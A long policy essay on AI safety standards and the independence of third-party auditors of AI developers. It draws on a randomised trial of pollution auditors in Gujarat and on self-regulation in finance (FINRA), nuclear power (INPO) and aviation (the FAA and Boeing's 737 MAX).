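Surveys like this can inform a decision about AI, as the Swiss developers' survey on the Apertus charter did in a small way, but someone still has to choose the questions and decide what to do when nurses and security engineers give different answers.

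People who see safety as a political question can also overstate their case. Whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work is a factual question that a vote can't settle. Engineers also can't test against a limit such as "no unacceptable manipulation" until somebody makes it more precise. Microsoft's plan divides the work sensibly. Decisions would be based on reliable testing and draw on industry's expertise, while governments would keep authority over the requirements.

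Even that division is not complete, because testers also make value judgements, such as how many attacks to try and whether to treat an unclear result as a pass. Whoever sets the limit should be able to see those decisions, since a strict limit offers little protection if the test is easy.

### The case for a narrow scope

Supporters of a short list can accept that choosing what goes on it is political and still think a short list is wise. An auditor can test whether a filter misses more than 1 per cent of a fixed set of dangerous requests, and a developer that fails knows what to repair. Nobody could run such a test for "human dignity". A standard that tried to cover every harm might become so vague that every company passed, or so long that companies put their effort into paperwork. On this view, employment, discrimination, privacy and consumer law should deal with the rest, enforced by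 regulators who already know those subjects.

This is a strong argument against turning the Dumfries headings directly into a standard. It is weaker as a defence of the Accord's choice of harms, because some harms to workers and users are easier to measure than the danger of a biological attack. An auditor can check whether a person who appeals against an automated decision gets an answer from a human within five days. Measuring how much a model would help someone make a pathogen takes a difficult experiment, and NIST is still consulting on how to run one.

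A short list does not guarantee enforcement either. The Accord is narrow and has no penalties, while the EU code has a longer list and is backed by a law. According to LaCasse, Bill Gates's open letter to Congress in December 2026 combined children's safety with rules for the largest developers, under one standalone regulator.

Other laws fill the gaps better in some countries than in others. European data-protection law lets people ask for human intervention when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, and the AI Act forbids most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work. European workers therefore have some protection outside the code, even though the EU has postponed the Act's rules on recruitment and management software.

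The reply is less convincing in the United States, which has long lacked a comprehensive federal privacy law. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about "disparate impact", where a practice harms one group more than others without proof of intent. Biased software often causes this kind of harm. According to Duball, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it was unclear which laws might apply to chatbot harms.

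Other laws tend to apply to the organisation that uses a model. An employer may be held responsible for a discriminatory dismissal even though it cannot inspect or retrain the model that recommended it. If thousands of employers use the same model, each may face a separate complaint about a fault that only the developer can fix.

A standard-setter could keep its tests narrow and still deal with this problem by naming, for each harm it left out, the law that applies, the office that enforces it, and what the developer must give that office when the fault lies in the model. An American warehouse worker dismissed over a loyalty score could then find out which office, if any, was responsible, and legislators could identify the harms that no office covers.

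## Do checks weaken when the checked company pays?

A standard with a clear list of harms and a measurable limit still depends on someone who will test the model and report a failure. The companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire their own auditors by the end of December 2026, and an auditor that could lose a contract over a harsh report has a reason to write a more lenient one. Developers can also influence auditors through access, because most auditors need permission to examine a frontier model and often need the developer's computers to run it.

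### Fees, access and compute

An auditor that depends on a client's fees can please the client without lying. It can choose easy cases to test, accept a doubtful explanation for an odd result, or describe a serious fault as minor. Fees can also weaken the standard itself, because firms that sell audits help write the rules for them and may hesitate to propose a test their customers would dislike.

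An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still isn't independent if it needs access to the developer's next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still decide who gets access. Outside testers rarely get it more than a few weeks before launch, and confidential contracts determine what they may publish. An evaluator may therefore avoid a finding that might lead the developer to deny it access next time. Similarly, standard-setters who have never examined a model closely have to take the developer's word that a proposed test is impractical.

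Too little compute can make even an honest audit lenient. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network once in every 1,000 attempts. An auditor that runs 100 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a break-in, while one that runs 5,000 has a better than 99 per cent chance. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the developers' computing budgets. They also describe tight limits on how many requests testers can send, and providers that swap in a weaker model at busy times without telling them. A committee that knows this may leave an expensive test out of a standard because only the developers could run it.

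### When concealment pays

If an auditor that cares only about money hides a serious fault it has found, it has a chance q of being caught and facing a penalty that costs it L, such as a lawsuit or the loss of its licence. If it reports the fault, it has a chance p of losing the client, and with it future fees worth V. It will therefore report the fault only if q × L is greater than p × V.

Suppose q is 5 per cent, L is $20 million, p is 60 per cent and V is $5 million. On average, hiding the fault then costs the auditor $1 million and reporting it costs $3 million, so hiding it is cheaper. If a third party assigns the auditor and the developer can't dismiss it, p falls to zero and reporting costs nothing, so reporting becomes the cheaper choice. The table adds two variations.

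| Arrangement | Average cost of hiding the fault (q × L) | Average cost of reporting it (p × V) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer hires the auditor and can drop it** | 5% × $20m = $1m | 60% × $5m = $3m | Hiding it |
| **Third party assigns the auditor** | 5% × $20m = $1m | 0% × $5m = $0 | Reporting it |
| **Third party assigns the auditor, but there is a 30% chance that the developer will shut it out next time** | 5% × $20m = $1m | 30% × $5m = $1.5m | Hiding it |
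| **Developer hires the auditor, but surprise rechecks raise the chance of detection to 20%** | 20% × $20m = $4m | 60% × $5m = $3m | Reporting it |

These figures are invented, and real auditors have consciences and reputations. Some clients may even prefer a strict auditor, to convince a sceptical customer. But the example suggests why assignment might fail on its own. A developer that controls access keeps some power over the auditor, and one that can't dismiss its auditor could still offer a secret payment, which would only have to exceed $1 million. Rechecks increase the payment needed. Higher penalties would also help, but in the first arrangement the penalty would have to exceed $60 million to make honesty more profitable, which may be more than a small auditing firm is worth.

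### A randomised trial with 473 factories

Economists have tested a similar idea on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hire and pay. The rules seemed strict, because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

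Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for some plants and not others. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 in the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

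- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was too little to cover the measurements at most of them.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
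- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

The researchers also arranged rechecks at some plants in the old system to test how honest its auditors had been. The auditors had reported only 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but 59 per cent were above it when rechecked. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant would appear compliant but not suspiciously clean.

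Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29 per cent of readings. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit.

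About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the researchers could not detect a change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system enlarged the difference, which fell to about 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings.

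The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting the electricity, for plants far above the limit. Many other plants could continue to exceed the limits by a smaller margin.

The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people doing the rechecks might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

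In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. Software now picks the auditor, so officials and auditors can't, and the plants pay a fixed fee. Payment by the company may therefore do little to weaken checks if the company can't choose the auditor or set the fee. The trial did not test this arrangement, though, because it paid auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study.

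### From factories to AI models

AI developers can choose who checks them, as the factories could under the old system. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reported in September that the two companies were selecting their own outside evaluators. Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for third-party audits have this conflict of interest, but caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

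Rechecks would be harder for AI than for chimney emissions. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney within days of each other should get similar readings, so a pattern of large gaps suggests cheating. But AI evaluators can disagree honestly because they have no agreed method for attacking a model or deciding when an attack has succeeded, and because the developer may have changed the model between tests. If auditors earned a bonus for matching the recheck, they might also copy the rechecker's method instead of looking for unfamiliar faults.

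The market for AI evaluation is also much smaller than Gujarat's audit market, which had 42 firms in the first year of the trial and hundreds of plants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. An evaluator with four possible clients loses much of its work when one leaves, so the pressure could be worse than in Gujarat. But a well-known evaluator has a reputation to protect, and outsiders might notice if a developer suddenly stopped using it.

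To change a company's behaviour, an honest audit also needs to carry a penalty for failure. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants that filed audits had their electricity or water disconnected at least once. A company that fails an audit under the White House Accord faces no official penalty, so better reports might change its behaviour less than they changed the plants' behaviour.

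### Interviews and a scorecard

Evidence from AI itself is weaker. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews about industry influence, held in early 2024, mostly with American experts in government, universities and civil society. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the companies' control of information in 9.

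Several of these accounts concern auditors' dependence on companies. Universities lack the machines for research on large models, so their researchers often work with companies. One expert thought this would favour research "useful to the player that has that infrastructure". Another recalled asking a small group at an ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had ties to the AI laboratory DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. A policy analyst said that auditors attend and speak at the same events as the companies, and thought this gave the companies some indirect influence.

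The interviews can identify ways companies might gain influence, but not how often companies use them or whether any rule changed as a result. The researchers showed each expert a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers, and they did not approach anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy in this area. By June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, so experts might answer differently today.

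In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied eight safety commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration by July 2024, and that nobody had arranged to check. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

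A company that scored zero may still have acted, since it may have had good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some signatories barely develop models, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them. The scores measure disclosure more than conduct, and without earlier scores they can't show whether the promises changed anything. They do show that outsiders could confirm little 17 months after the first companies signed.

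Brundage and colleagues know AI evaluation in practice much better, because several of them work for organisations that do it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. But those organisations could gain work if audits became more common, so readers should allow for that interest. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings, but this warning is not evidence that any have done so.

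None of this work compares auditors that developers chose with auditors that someone else assigned, so the case that fees corrupt AI audits rests mainly on incentives and on evidence from other industries. That is enough to justify precautions, but not to dismiss a particular audit because the developer paid for it.

### If only the developer has the model

Developers can reply that no reform will make auditors fully independent, because only developers can supply a frontier model. Auditors also need help from the developer's engineers, who can answer questions slowly without breaking any rule if they resent an audit. Developers also have good reason to screen auditors, since a careless one could leak trade secrets or a version of the model without safeguards.

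This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't mean that the developer should decide who gets access. A factory also controls access to its own chimney, yet Gujarat can close a plant that fails to submit an audit. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that signatories to the European code must also have independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

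A legal right to access would have to be detailed, or a reluctant developer could satisfy it with a slow connection and a weaker version of the model. It should specify the model version, the documents, how many weeks access lasts, how many requests are allowed, and which staff must answer questions. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* suggests that customers who want audited AI could encourage developers to grant access, but it adds that policymakers may need to act more directly.

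### Who should pay and choose

Pooling developers' payments is one way to weaken each company's hold over its auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. No single company could then cut off an evaluator's income. If payment were voluntary, the companies could still punish strict evaluators together by contributing less, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Brundage and colleagues list levies as an option, along with regulator-run funds and payment by insurers or business customers, but recommend none of these yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

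Pooling the fees would achieve little if each developer could still pick its auditor. Duflo and colleagues make this point about their own reform, since a plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one wherever the fee comes from. Anthropic's legislative proposal would let the government assign evaluators at random. *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reported that US state and federal lawmakers were putting forward their own ideas for third-party auditors by August 2026. They therefore still had a chance to write assignment into their bills.

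Assigning evaluators purely at random would be unwise for AI, because they specialise. Apollo Research mostly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, and neither would be an obvious choice to test a company's defences against theft. An official could instead draw lots among the evaluators qualified for each kind of test. With only two or three names in a draw, a developer could often guess which one would be chosen, but it still couldn't dismiss them. The appointment should probably last several years, since an evaluator needs time to learn how a company works.

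Accreditation could deter dishonesty among auditors. The non-profit Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of auditors, regular checks of their competence, protected ways to complain, and removal from the register for serious misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to audit the auditors under government-approved standards. Gujarat's experience suggests that certifying auditors does little to prevent dishonesty unless someone also checks their work.

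Accreditation could make the problem worse if the developers controlled it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI plan for their proposed Standards Authority to certify auditors. An auditor that upset one of them might then lose its certificate and all its clients. If it had six clients worth $5 million each, a 10 per cent chance of losing them all would cost it $3 million on average, as much as the 60 per cent chance of losing one client in the earlier example. A body that certifies auditors should therefore be independent of the companies they audit.

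Some proposals would give more of this work to private firms. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would have governments set the goals and license private regulators to develop the methods. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to schemes in which developers pick who certifies them, and would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would have to pay for harm that its auditor missed, so it would have a reason to want an accurate audit.

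An insurer loses money when the harms it covers occur, which gives it a reason for caution that an auditor whose only customer is the developer lacks. But Partnership on AI notes that insurance mainly covers legal liability, so an insurer might take little interest in harms for which nobody can sue. It also thinks auditing must improve before insurers can do much to promote it. And an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so its caution is less reliable for the very largest disasters.

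Investors could also create demand for audits. Miles Brundage told Fortune (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026) that they may want audits before they put billions into a company, and that a listed developer without auditors could face lawsuits if something went wrong. This could lead to more audits without making them stricter, because the developer might still choose its auditors.

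Public compute would help universities and other evaluators test models with downloadable weights. A state institute could also use it for rechecks, which the US testing centre could otherwise hardly afford on its small budget. Public compute is less useful for closed models, because a developer would have to copy the model, its most valuable asset, onto someone else's machines, giving thieves another chance to steal it. For closed models, a law could instead require the developer to reserve a fixed amount of machine time for the assigned auditor and record exactly which version the auditor tested.

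## How industry-run oversight has worked in finance, nuclear power and aviation

Companies in several industries already pay for the checks on their own work, and sometimes carry them out. American brokers fund FINRA, which writes their rules and can expel them. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Aircraft manufacturers employ people who approve parts of a new design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Google, Hassabis and the Treasury took FINRA as a model for AI oversight, and Amodei wants an agency like the FAA.

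| | FINRA | INPO | Boeing's FAA unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Merger of two older self-regulators in 2007 | Utilities founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident | FAA rule of 2005, after decades of delegating to individuals |
| **Who pays** | Member brokers | Member utilities | Boeing |
| **Who runs it** | 12 public and 10 industry governors | A board of utility executives | Boeing managers, under FAA oversight |
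| **Who approves the rules** | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | INPO sets its own; the nuclear regulator writes the binding ones | The FAA |
| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Poor grades, pressure from other operators, dearer insurance | None of its own; the FAA can refuse a certificate or withdraw the unit's authority |
| **Government backstop** | The SEC | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The FAA |
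| **Record** | Regular fines, but it missed large frauds | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, though INPO was not the only cause | Did not stop the flaw behind two 737 MAX crashes |

### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves and gave the SEC reserve powers. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as Frazier (2026) recounts in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. In 1938, Congress extended the model to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. Their association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA.

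FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, and membership became compulsory only in 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). The firms' fees fund FINRA. NCLA, a legal group that opposes FINRA's powers, has put FINRA's budget at almost $850 million and its staff at 3,600. Those figures are undated and probably old, but the budget is about 85 times that of the US government centre that tests AI models.

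FINRA's public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). They outnumber the industry governors, but an industry governor can still lead the board. The chairman is Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a brokerage group (FINRA, 2026).

A FINRA rule normally becomes binding in these steps:

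1. FINRA's staff draft the rule and its board approves it.
2. FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments.
3. The SEC has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review. It can extend that to 90 days, and the whole process can take up to 240.
4. Once the SEC approves the rule, every member must obey it.

The SEC can also add to or delete from FINRA's rules without waiting for FINRA to propose a change. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

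FINRA imposed roughly $90 million in fines in 2023. Its largest penalty was in 2021, when it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including $12.6 million in compensation for customers. These figures cover only the misconduct FINRA caught.

In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, discovered one of the worst failures. Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which owned Nasdaq and regulated its dealers, had let the practice continue. In 1996 the SEC censured the regulator, made it spend $100 million on better enforcement, and required it to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry.

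The SEC has not always made up for the self-regulator's mistakes. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who was running a $7 billion fraud. A committee that FINRA appointed reported in 2009 that staff had doubted whether they had authority over Stanford's certificates of deposit. The SEC, which had full legal powers, also left investors exposed for more than a decade. Its inspector general later found that its examiners had suspected the fraud since 1997.

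A more recent complaint is that FINRA did not label any high-risk brokerage firm "restricted" in the first year it had the power to, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved the label (Fortune, 2026). SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may gain from finding bad brokers, but it worked from public records that others can check.

### Copying FINRA for AI

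FINRA's supporters can fairly point out that investors have other protection when it fails, because the SEC writes its own rules and can examine and punish brokers directly. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, draws on the history of financial regulation in an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation, but not all of it. He wants to avoid locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

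The 2008 financial crisis supports Steele. Five large investment banks had joined a voluntary SEC programme that supervised their parent companies. One of the five, Bear Stearns, needed a rescue that March, and another, Lehman Brothers, went bankrupt in September. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that month and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". Even that programme was run by a regulator with a staff and a rulebook, whereas the planned Standards Authority would have no federal regulator of frontier AI behind it.

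Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could work if its founders make the right design choices at the start. Their main worry about industry funding comes from the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. A public majority on the board is not enough for them either, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would divide the work by who pays for it:

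- **Writing the standards.** Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for this.
- **Building shared testing tools.** The AI companies should pay, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- **Testing the models.** Institutions with a record of public service should do this. For example, RAND could contribute its experience with classified research and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

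They would also tie the companies' money to access in multi-year agreements, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. Access would include models that a company uses only internally. Results would come in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details about dangerous abilities. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats.

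Most of these choices are sensible, but Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from. Their rule that no AI company's money should influence the standards would, if read strictly, exclude even a compulsory levy. An exception seems reasonable if the government collects the levy, since Congress has so far given the government's own testing centre very little money.

The Constitution limits the power such a body could have. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress generally cannot let a private body coerce people unless public officials keep the final say. FINRA ran into this limit when it tried to expel the broker Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After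 Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). The ruling was preliminary, and the Washington Examiner reported that Alpine lost its broader challenge in April 2026. FINRA can therefore keep operating, but an AI body that wanted to keep a developer's model off the market would need to allow for prompt government review.

Frazier sees a dilemma in how closely the government should supervise the private body. A court may strike down the arrangement if supervision is too loose, but the approvals and appeals that come with close supervision may take away the speed that justified using a private body. The history of finance points towards closer supervision, because Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over self-regulators in 1975 after they had performed poorly.

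Frazier proposes several smaller private bodies instead of one powerful AI regulator. The cybersecurity agency CISA might supervise one for cyber risks, and the health department another for biological risks. CAISI, as the US testing centre was then called, would decide which models were advanced enough to need testing and set a minimum standard for all the private bodies. These bodies could write tests and carry out audits, but a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or stop a release.

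This division puts public control where it matters most, but it suits specialised products better than general-purpose models. One model may be able to help with both hacking and pathogens, so its developer would have to satisfy several bodies. It is also unclear which existing agency would supervise tests for models that escape human control.

Thomas prefers a single body supervised by an agency built from part of CAISI. Independent governors would hold a two- or three-seat majority on its board, and only the board could remove its members. That would protect the board from the president, who can now dismiss the heads of federal agencies. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors, is less protected because the SEC appoints its board. *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, notes this difference between the PCAOB and FINRA. Thomas's system would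 still be open to political pressure, though, because the agency would have to approve every rule.

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, such as higher pay and industry funding, but says it never has. That claim is too strong, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scales. It does not pay engineers $1 million a year, Thomas's benchmark for AI talent, but it shows that Congress can fund expertise without letting the industry write the rules.

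### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

A reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

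About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other utilities to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, asks about past mistakes and compares the plant with the best its members have seen elsewhere. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5 and briefs the utility's chief executive. Other chief executives learn the grades at a private meeting, so a poor grade is embarrassing. The reports stay confidential, which encourages staff to admit mistakes. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

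Insurance adds financial pressure. Camacho reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

Nuclear operators also share the cost of a very large accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each must buy private insurance and then contribute if damage at any plant exceeds that plant's coverage. Reddy argues that this gives every operator a stake in the others' safety. The argument is sound today, because the contribution can now exceed $150 million per reactor. It explains less well why utilities founded INPO, because the contribution was capped at only $5 million per reactor in 1979 and the claims from Three Mile Island never exceeded the plant's own insurance. The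 utilities probably had more to fear from the public and the NRC, since another accident could have closed all their plants.

INPO has also relied on the NRC's power to close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner acted only after the NRC shut it down in 1987. INPO then condemned the company's management in letters to its board, and the chief executive left the following year.

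American nuclear plants have improved since INPO began. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Average output rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum to about 90 per cent over roughly the same period. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

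INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and plants changed owners. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) estimated that deregulation and consolidation raised plants' operating performance by about 10 per cent. INPO's peer reviewers and the NRC's inspectors also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

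INPO is struggling to recruit newcomers. Of nine companies in an Energy Department programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. Some of the others have not built a reactor before and regard INPO as an extra cost. The NRC also plans fewer inspections at existing plants, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. Fewer inspections could weaken the threat of closure that helped create this culture, just as companies outside INPO start to build reactors.

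INPO has proved hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. In its final report, the commission called for the body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the oil industry, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that institute.

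### How Boeing helped to certify the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises people at the manufacturers to do some of the work. Since a rule of 2005 it has also been able to authorise a whole unit within a company. Certification of a new model then works like this:

1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which safety rules apply.
2. The manufacturer writes plans for showing that the aircraft meets them, and the FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate.
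3. Employees in the company's unit check the delegated tests and calculations and approve them on the FAA's behalf.
4. The FAA issues the certificate.

About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA delegated more as the 737 MAX project advanced. It had handed over 28 of 87 certification plans early on and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

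The fatal flaw was in MCAS, software that automatically pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail surface about four times farther than originally planned and act on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

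The inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA an updated safety assessment after strengthening MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities had found in 2019 that officials received information about MCAS in fragments and so could not properly assess it.

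In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

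Although some blamed delegation, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system was effective and should continue. It could point to the long decline in fatal crashes while the FAA was delegating work. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also describes industry consortia as an important reason for better safety in aviation and nuclear power. One example is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and the FAA study accident data together. The team reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent in the decade to 2008, but its own contribution is hard to measure because better aircraft and training were part of that improvement.

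The safety team and Boeing's unit did different jobs, however. Airlines shared accident data, while Boeing's representatives had to approve a product that their employer, which set their pay, was in a hurry to sell. Their knowledge of the aircraft was an advantage only if they felt able to pass it on.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it, and allowed penalties for companies that interfere with them. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that managers could still punish these employees through pay and layoffs. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let the company resume that work in alternate weeks. If Congress created an AI regulator on the FAA's model, with the power to block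 a release, it would also have to decide how much of the testing the regulator could leave to developers and how to protect the employees who did it.

### Conditions for effective self-regulation

Industry-run oversight has worked best when several of these conditions were present, though no study has isolated the effect of each.

A supervisor that could overrule the industry body was important in every case. The SEC forced changes at FINRA's predecessor, and the NRC forced changes at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Allen Stanford's fraud and the Boeing 737 MAX show that the supervisor also needs enough knowledge and staff to notice problems.

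Industry-run oversight also has to make it hard for companies to leave. FINRA membership is compulsory, and insurance has much the same effect on INPO membership. Brokers regulated themselves for 45 years before membership became fully compulsory, so an AI body could start as a voluntary one, as Hassabis proposes. Nguyen and colleagues note that under his plan, companies would have to take part to release a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Congress would have to impose that requirement.

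The shared risk from an accident matters most where the law does not require companies to join the oversight body. Nuclear utilities accept harsh criticism from one another because an accident at one would hurt them all, whereas brokers mostly do not suffer when another broker cheats its customers.

Finally, the people doing the checks need some independence from the managers whose product they check. INPO's visiting teams include employees of other utilities, while Boeing's representatives had to keep working for managers whose work they might have delayed.

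| Condition | Google's FARO | Standards Authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor able to overrule** | Yes, a federal agency | None | None |
| **Compulsory membership** | For frontier developers, though Google calls the audits voluntary | Undecided | No |
| **Shared exposure to an accident** | No pooled liability | None announced | None |
| **Checkers independent of the developer** | Auditor under contract to the developer | Certified auditors; who would choose them is not announced | Internal team, plus an auditor the developer hires |

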